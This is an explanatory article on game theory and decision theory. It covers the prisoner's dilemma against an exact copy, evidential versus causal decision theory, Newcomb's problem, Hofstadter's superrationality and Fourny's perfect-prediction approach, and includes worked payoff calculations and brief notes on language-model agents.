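# Cooperation between agents that predict each other's decisions, including copies of themselves

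## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Game theorists usually assume that players decide independently, so one player's choice doesn't affect the others' choices. That assumption becomes doubtful when one player can predict another well, and most doubtful when both run the same decision procedure, meaning the rule, program or reasoning that turns a description of a situation into a choice. A player can then infer something about the other's choice from its own. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what a rational player should do with that information, and much of their disagreement concerns the prisoner's dilemma.

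### The game

Most accounts credit the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

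Numerical payoffs can replace the prison sentences, with higher numbers being better. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) uses the payoffs below in its experiments, where language models play the game. Each cell lists the agent's own payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

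If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperation. An agent can work this out from its own payoffs alone, without considering whether the other player is rational. Two players who both follow this argument get 1 each, although they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

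A game has this structure, whatever the exact numbers, if each player ranks being the lone defector first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third and being the lone cooperator last. In the encyclopedia's other example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so they don't trade.

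The standard solution concept for games, the Nash equilibrium, comes from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. (A strategy may be a single action or a lottery over actions.) Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperation alone would see their payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching alone. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Checking for an equilibrium means changing one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed, which is questionable when the other player is a copy, though it does no harm when they are a stranger.

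The prisoner's dilemma is also symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and swapping the players changes nothing. Both players can therefore receive the same description of the game, word for word, without being told which player they are.

### An exact copy as the opponent

In this version of the dilemma, the other player is an exact copy of the agent and runs the same decision procedure. The two cannot communicate, but each knows that the other is a copy. (A near-copy runs a procedure that usually gives the same answer.) In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put a person and her perfect psychological twin in separate rooms. Each gets a million dollars if both cooperate and a thousand if both defect. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a machine version, in which the agent can see that its opponent's source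 code is identical to its own.

If the same procedure receives the same description, it returns the same answer. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) therefore rules out the outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, leaving only mutual cooperation, with payoffs (2, 2), and mutual defection, with payoffs (1, 1).

This depends on two conditions. The inputs have to match in every respect that affects the choice; a copy that reads "you are player two" where the agent reads "you are player one" has been given a slightly different problem. And the procedure must not draw on separate sources of chance. Two copies of a program that tosses a coin will often act differently, even though they are the same program. Randomness does not rescue defection, though. If both copies cooperate with probability *p* and their tosses are independent, each expects

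2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*,

which is highest when *p* is 1. Among all the procedures that two copies could share, the one that always cooperates pays each of them the most.

The dominance argument relies on two comparisons, 3 against 2 and 1 against 0, but the outcomes worth 3 and 0 can't occur when the copy makes the same choice as the agent. This doesn't show that the agent should cooperate. A defender of the argument will answer that the agent has no control over the copy's choice and would still do better by defecting, whichever choice the copy makes. Whether that answer is good depends on what "would" means here, which is a question for decision theory.

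### Two formulas

Everyone in the debate accepts that dominance arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as settled when it depends on whether she studies. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the state of the world does not depend on the act. But a state can depend on an act in two senses. The act may cause the state, or it may be evidence that the state holds. Studying does both. Cooperating with a copy in another room is evidence about the copy's choice but does not cause it.

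Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. Its formula goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, which the philosopher Brad Armendt sets out. In slightly altered notation, the value of an act *A* is

V(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × U(*A* and *S*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *S* of the world, U is how good the result is, and P(*S* | *A*) is the probability of the state *given* the act. For an agent facing an exact copy, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given that the agent cooperates, and 0 given that the agent defects. So

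V(cooperate) = 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2
V(defect) = 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

and an agent that follows EDT cooperates.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are expected to be best. It has several formulations. In David Lewis's, the states are hypotheses *K* about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does, and the agent weighs them by their plain probabilities:

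EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*A* and *K*).

There are two hypotheses to consider here, since the copy will either cooperate whatever the agent does or defect whatever the agent does. Let *q* be the probability of the first. Then

EU(cooperate) = 2*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 2*q*
EU(defect) = 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Defection comes out ahead by exactly 1, for every value of *q*. An agent that follows CDT defects.

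A CDT agent can be quite sure that its copy will match it and still prefer to defect. If it expects to cooperate, it sets *q* at 1 and calculates that defecting would bring 3 instead of 2. If it expects to defect, it sets *q* at 0 and calculates that defecting brings 1 instead of 0. The resemblance affects the agent's estimate of *q*, but *q* has the same value in the calculations for both actions, so it cancels. The EDT calculation uses a different probability for each action, and the whole case for cooperating comes from that difference.

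Two copies of an EDT agent therefore earn 2 each, and two copies of a CDT agent earn 1 each. Defenders of CDT know this and don't regard it as a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce one. Two other positions also favor cooperating in this game, but for different reasons than EDT. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality is that ideal reasoners in the same position reach the same answer and should choose knowing that. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. An FDT agent facing its copy therefore chooses as if it were deciding for both of them, and cooperates.

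### Newcomb's problem

The same split appears in a puzzle with only one player, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. EDT's formula gives a value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both, so the agent should take one. Under CDT's formula, the agent should take both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and taking both always yields $1,000 more.

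David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner chooses whether to take a sure thousand, and receives a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand behind. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other's choice replaces the prediction. On his account, a Newcomb problem requires only a process that could serve as a prediction and that the agent cannot influence, whether or not anyone uses it to predict. His leading example was building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the agent's situation and seeing what it does. The other prisoner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand in Newcomb's problem and to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, however alike the two players are.

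### Three ways to predict another agent

Lewis could leave open how the prediction works because he thought the method made no difference to what the agent should do. For anyone who thinks it might matter, three cases are worth distinguishing.

The agent knows that the other player is a copy running the same decision procedure, so it learns what the copy will do by making its own decision. It needs no access to the copy's workings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will show the same answer for that sum, although no signal passes between them. The agent gets its prediction only as it decides, so it cannot see the copy's choice first and then respond.

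An agent may be able to read the other player's program, or run it in a simulated environment, before acting, even if that program is nothing like its own. The agent can then use conditional strategies, such as cooperating only with programs that cooperate. Whoever writes a program that others will read can also causally influence what those others do, and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough to analyse the game between the programmers. If each program begins by running the other, however, neither ever finishes. A program is also only partly predictable if it has access to randomness that the simulator cannot foresee, a problem that *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) addresses.

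Two agents may know only that they have tended to answer alike. Kundu and colleagues imagine a pair that gave the same responses, decisions and justifications 95% of the time over extensive testing. This kind of evidence is the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret. Agreement on science questions may be weak evidence of agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, and a correlation can hold without any shared reasoning behind it. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, but repainting one would not change the color of the other. Under EDT, a correlation matters if it remains after the agent accounts for everything else it knows. Under FDT, it matters only if the two choices come from the same computation, or from one computation and an accurate model of it.

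### Software and people

Software is copied all the time, so a program can face an exact copy of itself, which no human has ever done. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that different people may well send copies or near-copies of the same program to act for them. Kundu and colleagues observe that agents in strategic interactions already often run on the same family of language models, partly because users all want one of the few most capable ones. To be exact copies, though, they say such agents must share the same base model, quantization (the numerical precision at which the model runs), surrounding software and instructions. Two customers who use one model to haggle with each other will normally have given it different instructions, so each agent faces a near-copy at best.

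The puzzle is also better defined when the agents are software. A common complaint about Newcomb's problem is that nobody explains how the predictor is so accurate, which leaves room to suspect that the story is incoherent. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, reply that one can fill in the details for AI agents, because one can run several copies of a program, erase its memory or inspect its code. They add that this does not make human intuitions about such cases more reliable.

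People do face the weaker version. Lewis thought that prisoner's dilemmas were common in real life and that a fellow prisoner might be a good enough replica to raise the same question as Newcomb's problem. He was therefore impatient with people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to learn from. How accurate the replica must be depends on the payoffs.

### Cooperation for other reasons

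Much of the cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas comes from mechanisms that change the consequences of defecting, or what the players care about, until the dominance argument for defecting no longer applies. A CDT agent will then cooperate too, even with a player quite unlike itself, and neither player needs to predict a similar mind.

Repeating the game is the best-known way to make cooperation rational. Suppose the same two players meet in every round, and each counts a payoff in the next round as worth γ times the same payoff now, with γ below 1. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting is worth 3 at once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + γ/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is ½ or more. Repetition also complicated the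 first experiment on the game, in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. The pair did not defect throughout, but John Nash commented that this showed nothing about what would be rational in a single round.

Reputation extends the same idea to third parties, who hear about a defection and later withhold cooperation from the defector. It can be fragile: Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model of players on a social network in which the largest group able to sustain cooperation goes from everyone to no one as the parameters gradually change.

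Contracts change the payoffs directly. If an enforceable agreement fines each defector more than 1, defecting yields less than 2 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice.

Altruism is the easiest of these to confuse with cooperation between copies, since one might expect an agent to be fond of its copy. Suppose an agent adds to its own payoff some fraction *w* of the other player's. Against a cooperator, it then values cooperating at 2 + 2*w* and defecting at 3. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 3*w* and defecting at 1 + *w*. If *w* is above ½, cooperating is better in both cases, so the agent will cooperate even with a stranger who is certain to defect. An EDT agent that cares only about its own payoff will defect against that stranger, because it would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

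## Superrationality and its premises

Few opponents are exact copies. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that players don't have to be copies to make the same choice, so long as they all reason perfectly. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, first made the argument in a *Scientific American* column of June 1983. It has three premises and draws two conclusions from them:

1. Every player is in the same position, with the same options, payoffs and information.
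2. Sound reasoning about that position leads to only one answer.
3. Every player reasons perfectly, knows that the others do, knows that they know it, and so on.
4. So all the players will give the same answer.
5. So each player should give the answer that is best for them if everyone gives it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, that answer is to cooperate. Hofstadter compared the players to two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. Hofstadter calls a player *superrational* if it reasons perfectly and takes into account that the other players are superrational.

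The idea is older than the name "superrationality", and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who did not argue for it strongly and later favored a different solution. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977 and 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis aimed to show that reason prescribes cooperation in a single round under certain conditions, a more guarded claim than Hofstadter's.

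### The twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends. Each had to reply with a single letter, C or D, which would serve as their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a lone defector would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

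Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15, and each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43. Even the defectors earned $14 less than they would have if all twenty had cooperated, which supports the case for cooperating. But the case for defecting also has support, because a defector who had switched alone would have dropped from $43 to $18, and a cooperator who had switched alone would have gone from $15 to $39.

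None of the cooperators Hofstadter quotes gave the superrational argument as their reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, Charles Brenner did not want to go on record as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Scott Buresh came closest to reasoning as Hofstadter had hoped. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate, which was a very good estimate. He then worked out that defecting against six or seven cooperators pays about three times as much as joining them, and defected. Hofstadter objected that this last calculation favors defecting whatever the estimate is. Buresh had used his own inclination as evidence about the others' choices, but then treated those choices as unconnected with his own.

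The experiment was a weak test of the argument. In his letter, Hofstadter described the recipients as about equally bright, but he also told them that they should hope to be the only defector. He later wished he had added a paragraph stressing that everyone was rational and that everyone had been told so. Without that paragraph, the third premise was at best partly true.

### When the best common answer is random

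The column also describes the Platonia dilemma, in which a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers who cannot contact each other. Anyone who sends a telegram within 48 hours wins a billion dollars, provided that nobody else sends one. Nobody wins if all twenty send telegrams or if none do, so any definite answer fails if everyone gives it.

Superrational players can still agree on a probability. Suppose each sends a telegram with probability *p*, using their own die. A given player wins if they send and the other nineteen do not, which has probability

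*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = 19*p*, so *p* = 1/20. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then

20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹ ≈ 0.377.

There is a 36% chance that nobody sends one and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Each player's chance of winning is about 1.9%. The dice have to be independent, because twenty copies of a program that used the same list of random numbers would all send or all stay silent.

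Players still have a reason to defect. A player who knew that the other nineteen were rolling dice could send a telegram without rolling and win with probability 0.377, twenty times the chance that rolling gives. Rolling is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, show that in every Nash equilibrium of this game at least one player is certain to send. If all twenty follow the same rule, they all send telegrams and nobody wins the prize.

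Many people asked Hofstadter why someone who lost the die roll shouldn't send a telegram anyway, since they had nothing to lose. He replied that a person who would do that had never really decided to abide by the die. The reply is fair, since rolling and then sending regardless amounts to always sending, which wins nothing if everyone does it. But it won't persuade someone who doubts that their own decision is evidence of what the other nineteen will do.

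Hofstadter ended the column with a real game of this kind, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard, and the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 readers would think the problem through. Their best common policy would have been for each of them to enter once with probability 1/6,667, which makes the expected prize nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 postcards and letters came in. The 1,133 requests for a single entry would alone have cut the prize to about $880. Another 33 people asked for a million entries, 14 asked for a googolplex (a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and some defined numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest, so the prize was effectively zero.

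Hofstadter considered the real cooperators to be the people who had rolled, lost, and so sent nothing, rather than those who sent in a "1". Finney (2006), in *Superrationality*, a message to an online mailing list, describes doing this with a book of random numbers, after guessing that there would be 100,000 participants. But a single entrant who writes "1,000,000" reduces the prize to a dollar at most. A lottery open to the public could never have met the third premise, and Hofstadter said he had expected the result.

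### One position, one answer

The first premise rules out a great many games. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. There is no common answer that is best for both, so the argument has nothing to recommend. (How similar agents might divide unequal gains is a separate problem.)

Symmetry isn't always enough either. Tohmé and Viglizzo give a symmetric game with three options in which two players get 3 each if they both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 each if they both choose the third, and nothing if they differ. The first two options are equally good common answers, so two superrational players could choose different ones and get nothing. In another example, the players get 1 each if they choose differently and 0 if they match. The best common answer is to toss a coin, which gives each player only ½ on average, while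 either pure Nash equilibrium gives both players 1. To reach one of those equilibria, the players would need some way to settle who chooses which option.

Bob Wolf, a logician and friend of Hofstadter's, rejected the second premise. He called the dilemma a paradox with no rational solution and said he would therefore defect. Hofstadter objected to the "therefore", since Wolf had just denied that logic gave an answer. Finney accepts that there is one answer and that all rational players will give it, which makes Finney's objection harder to dismiss. Finney argues that rational players never choose a dominated option, so they will all defect, which is the agreement that step 4 predicts. On this view, step 5 compares mutual defection with an outcome that rational players had already ruled out.

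Hofstadter can reply that the dominance argument works only if the other player's choice stays the same whichever option one picks, and that step 4 gives a reason to doubt this. Finney can answer that step 4 implies only that the choices will match, which they also do if both players defect. Neither can win by appealing to what "rational" means. Howard points out that the assumption that all players are rational has no clear content until someone defines rationality, and the two sides disagree about how to define it in this game. Hofstadter himself wrote that a player who is sure of an answer should be equally sure that the others have given it, whether that answer is to defect or to cooperate. The first four steps are therefore consistent with either answer, and the case for cooperating depends entirely on the fifth.

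### Who counts as superrational

Intelligence isn't enough to make a player superrational. Wolf, a logician, defected, and Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, did so without hesitation. Finney recalls that many people followed Hofstadter's reasoning up to the last step and then concluded that, since the other player was going to cooperate, they could do better by defecting. They aren't superrational by Hofstadter's definition, but they understand the argument as well as anyone and could recite it convincingly. A player therefore needs to know whether the others will act on the argument.

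A small doubt about whether others will cooperate can grow. In a game that Wolf invented, twenty former classmates sit alone in cubicles, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If each of them refrains independently with the same probability, that probability has to be above about 89%. Hofstadter imagined a player who starts out sure that everyone will refrain, then suspects that one person might waver. The player realizes that this suspicion is a kind of wavering, infers that all the others are wavering too, and ends up pushing the button. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". Inferring others' thinking from one's own was supposed to lead players to cooperate,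 but here it leads them to push the button, and it does so faster when they think more quickly.

In a second column, in September 1983, Hofstadter relied on a weaker condition than perfect reasoning. He wrote that people who know they are typical members of a group should act as if their choice were going to be multiplied many times over. This condition is easier to satisfy, but it can mislead badly. In his own experiment, a friend who cooperated and expected the other nineteen to do the same was wrong about fourteen of them.

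Howard avoided the problem by making the players computer programs that can read each other's code, so that no player has to assume the others are rational. He credited the economist Ken Binmore with the underlying idea that players might recognize each other's type.

### Does one choice settle the others?

Binmore (2015) is also among the firmest defenders of defection. In *Why all the fuss?*, he calls the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. His mother used to ask him what would happen if everybody behaved as he did, and he would silently answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me." He thinks Spinoza and Kant made the same mistake as his mother.

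This is an objection to Hofstadter's move from step 4 to step 5. The prediction that two people will choose alike doesn't imply that one person's choice can bring about the other's. Howard mentions an example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that shows how strange the move can look, in which a Calvinist abstains from sin in order to *have been* saved. Sidney Nagel, one of the twenty friends, lost sleep over the problem but concluded, like Binmore, that nothing he did would affect anyone else, so he might as well treat the other choices as already fixed.

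Hofstadter answered with another division example, in which a pile of envelopes on your desk contains other people's answers to 507 ÷ 13. You have written 49, but after checking your work you change it to 39. The answers in the envelopes don't change, but you now expect them to be 39 too. In the same way, he argued, a player who is persuaded to cooperate should come to believe that the other players' sealed choices are also to cooperate.

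This shows that the argument needs no telepathy or backward causation. It doesn't resolve Binmore's objection, because Binmore can agree that the player's beliefs should change and still ask why that is a reason to cooperate. The arithmetic comparison also fails here, because the children write 39 since it is correct, and would have to even if some other common answer paid better, whereas step 5 selects an answer *because* it pays better when everyone gives it. To justify that step, Hofstadter needs a decision rule that lets a player count others' matching choices as part of an option's outcome. EDT supplies one such rule and FDT another. Hofstadter never wrote out a full theory of his own, as an entry on the online forum LessWrong points out.

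The gap is easier to see in Tohmé and Viglizzo's formal version, which separates what superrational players believe from what they do. In game theory, a player's *type* is a complete description of the player's beliefs, including beliefs about other players' beliefs. A player of a superrational type is certain that all the other players are of the same type and that they will all choose an action that gives the highest payoff if everyone chooses it. The players' minds don't need to be similar in any other respect. Two players count as having the same type if they expect the same actions from the corresponding players and those players' types match in turn.

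A player could hold all these beliefs and still defect, as a CDT agent does even when it is sure that its copy will cooperate. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a separate requirement that a superrational player choose the same action it expects from the others. They then prove that if a symmetric game has exactly one best common action, players who hold these beliefs and meet the requirement will all choose it. The proof is correct, but Binmore rejects the added requirement, which Tohmé and Viglizzo themselves describe as a constraint on top of maximizing one's payoff.

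### Dropping the assumption that others' choices stay fixed

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) reaches Hofstadter's conclusion without using symmetry. The test for a Nash equilibrium holds everyone else's choices fixed. Fourny assumes instead that if a player had chosen differently, the others would have predicted that choice correctly and everyone would still have acted rationally.

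These assumptions lead to a procedure for eliminating outcomes. Each player has a highest payoff that they can guarantee, whatever the others do. The procedure deletes every outcome that gives some player less than that, since nobody would knowingly accept it. It then recalculates the guaranteed payoffs using only the remaining outcomes, and repeats until there are no more outcomes to delete. The procedure requires that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, and it doesn't allow randomizing.

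Take a game in which Row has the standard payoffs, but Column would rather join in cooperation than exploit it. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hofstadter's argument doesn't apply, because the players are in different positions. In standard game theory, Row defects because defecting is Row's dominant strategy, Column foresees this and defects too, and each gets a payoff of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such games "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemmas, because Column has to know that Row is rational.

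Each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the first round of Fourny's procedure eliminates the two outcomes in which a player gets 0. In the remaining outcomes, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row would not knowingly accept 1, so the second round eliminates mutual defection. This leaves only mutual cooperation, with payoffs of 2 and 3. Fourny also gives a larger game, with three options for each player, in which the procedure leads to payoffs of 6 and 8, compared with 5 and 6 in the only Nash equilibrium.

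A defender of CDT will say that Row should still defect at the end, because Column is cooperating and Row would get 3. Fourny answers that Column would have predicted the defection and defected too, since cooperating would have given Column 0 and defecting guarantees at least 1. Row would then have got 1. Fourny regards this as a third kind of decision theory. Like CDT and unlike EDT, it is about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, but it allows other people's choices to vary with the agent's even without a causal link.

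If the procedure leaves an outcome, it leaves only one, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In symmetric games, that outcome is always the one Hofstadter's argument selects. But the procedure sometimes eliminates every outcome, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other. They get 2 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the procedure first eliminates the crash, which gives both drivers 0. Without the crash, driving straight guarantees 3, and the procedure eliminates the remaining outcomes because none gives 3 to both drivers. By Hofstadter's argument, both drivers should swerve, but on Fourny's assumptions the game has no solution. In a computer search of 12 million games with three options per player, about 9 million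 had a solution.

Perfect prediction is a strong assumption. Fourny correctly notes that players only need to believe in it for the procedure to describe what they will do, but a player who believes in it mistakenly can cooperate with a defector and get 0. In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (2017), Fourny examines weaker assumptions proposed by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass. Their players don't treat each other's choices as fixed, but they don't predict them perfectly either. They can rule out an option only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other option. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating yields 0 or 2 and defecting yields 1 or 3, so neither option is ruled out and these players may cooperate or defect.

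## One's own choice as evidence about a similar agent

Hofstadter's players can infer something about each other only if they reason perfectly, while players who follow EDT need only a correlation between their choices, whatever its source. Lewis noted that two prisoners may decide alike because both are rational or because they share irrational habits. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem with the other prisoner as the predictor, and worked out how unreliable that predictor can be before EDT and CDT recommend the same choice.

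### How strong the evidence has to be

Let *s* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and *t* the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. With the standard payoffs,

V(cooperate) = 2*s*
V(defect) = 3*t* + 1(1 − *t*) = 1 + 2*t*

so an EDT agent cooperates when *s* − *t* is greater than ½.

The agent's decision depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks the other player is 60% likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates, and 5% likely if the agent defects. The gap is 0.55, so the agent cooperates, for an expected payoff of 1.2 instead of 1.1. Now suppose the probabilities are 95% and 60%. The other player is much more likely to cooperate whichever choice the agent makes, but the gap is only 0.35, so the agent defects, for an expected payoff of 2.2 instead of 1.9.

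If the players make the same choice with probability *m*, whether the agent cooperates or defects, then *s* = *m* and *t* = 1 − *m*. The condition becomes 2*m* − 1 > ½, so the agent cooperates when *m* is above ¾. Kundu and colleagues imagine a pair who gave the same answers 95% of the time. If they matched as often in the prisoner's dilemma, each would expect a payoff of 1.9 from cooperating and 1.1 from defecting, so both would cooperate.

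Lewis's formula also covers other payoffs. Let *r* be the agent's gain from defecting divided by its gain from the other player's cooperation. EDT and CDT disagree when the probability of a match is above (1 + *r*)/2. (If that probability depends on what the agent does, Lewis averages the two values, which gives the same condition as the gap between *s* and *t*.) In his version of the dilemma, the agent gains a thousand dollars by defecting and a million if the other prisoner cooperates, so the threshold is 50.05%. Because this is so low, he thought an ordinary fellow prisoner might be a good enough replica. With the standard payoffs, *r* is ½ and the threshold is 75%, which is much harder for a stranger to meet. Below the threshold, EDT and CDT agents both defect.

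Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the two puzzles are the same. The threshold is the same either way, because it depends only on the payoffs and the two conditional probabilities.

### The case for defecting

Lewis would defect even above the threshold, however certain the two players were of deciding alike. His reason was that a prisoner is "better off if he rats than he would be if he didn't", "ratting" being his word for defecting. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

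1. The agent cannot affect the other player's choice.
2. Whatever that choice is, the agent gets more by defecting.
3. If an option pays more in every case, and the agent cannot affect which case it is in, then that option is the rational one.

The description of the game guarantees premise 1, unless the agent suspects that it might itself be a simulation on which the other player's choice depends. The payoffs guarantee premise 2. Defenders of EDT reject premise 3. They would accept it only if the agent's choice also gave no evidence about which case it was in.

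*Evidential Equilibria* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) treats it as elementary logic that an act is best if it is best both when some proposition is true and when it is false. But the student who saw no point in studying for her exam could appeal to the same rule, so logic alone can't settle which kinds of dependence an agent may ignore.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional sentence. Defenders of EDT rely on indicative conditionals, such as "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates", which everyone accepts, while Lewis relied on counterfactuals. If an agent defects against its copy and gets 1, Lewis would say that had it cooperated, the copy would still have defected and the agent would have got 0. He excluded "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which one infers that a different choice would have had different causes, and that those causes would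 have led the copy to choose differently too.

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. In Leslie's example, an agent and the agent's exact double are in different halves of the universe. If the agent throws a stone at a bird, the double does too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the second throw, and holds that it is as good as real causation for getting the second bird killed. Lewis could accept that the second throw is guaranteed, since he accepted that the two prisoners might be certain to match, but he would deny that this gives the agent a reason to throw.

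### Why the defectors aren't rich

Agents that cooperate with their copies get 2, while agents that defect get 1, and both kinds can predict this. Defenders of EDT infer that the defectors have made a mistake, an argument Lewis reports as the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis answered that the two kinds of agent never had the same opportunities. An agent whose copy cooperates can choose between 2 and 3 and takes 2, while an agent whose copy defects can choose between 0 and 1 and takes 1. Only the defector took the better option available to it, though both of its options were worse than the cooperator's. Lewis agreed with the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that this is no argument against being rational.

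Then he asked whether his opponents had to accept that moral too, and concluded, with regret, that they didn't. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces that the million will be in the opaque box only if the agent is going to make whichever choice EDT condemns. If EDT condemned taking one box, then taking one box would be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The same goes for taking both boxes. If EDT were indifferent, there would be no million either way, so taking both boxes would be better by a thousand. Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so no predictor can carry out this policy. Although a predictor can reward the choice that CDT condemns, as in Newcomb's problem, an agent can't knowingly expect a predictor to reward the choice that EDT condemns.

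Lewis called the result a standoff. The taunt is not an independent argument for EDT, because an EDT agent already counts an option as rational when choosing it is a sign of ending up rich. A CDT agent judges options by a different standard and has no reason to be embarrassed by failing this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the reply about rewarding irrationality is too weak. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, however they decide, unlike a predictor invented to enrich people for following a silly rule, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Anyone can therefore get the million by predictably taking one box. Similarly, when an agent faces its copy, any procedure that leads to cooperation earns 2. Lewis's point about unequal opportunities still holds, because by the time an agent is choosing, it can't change what its copy does.

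### Knowing one's own inclinations

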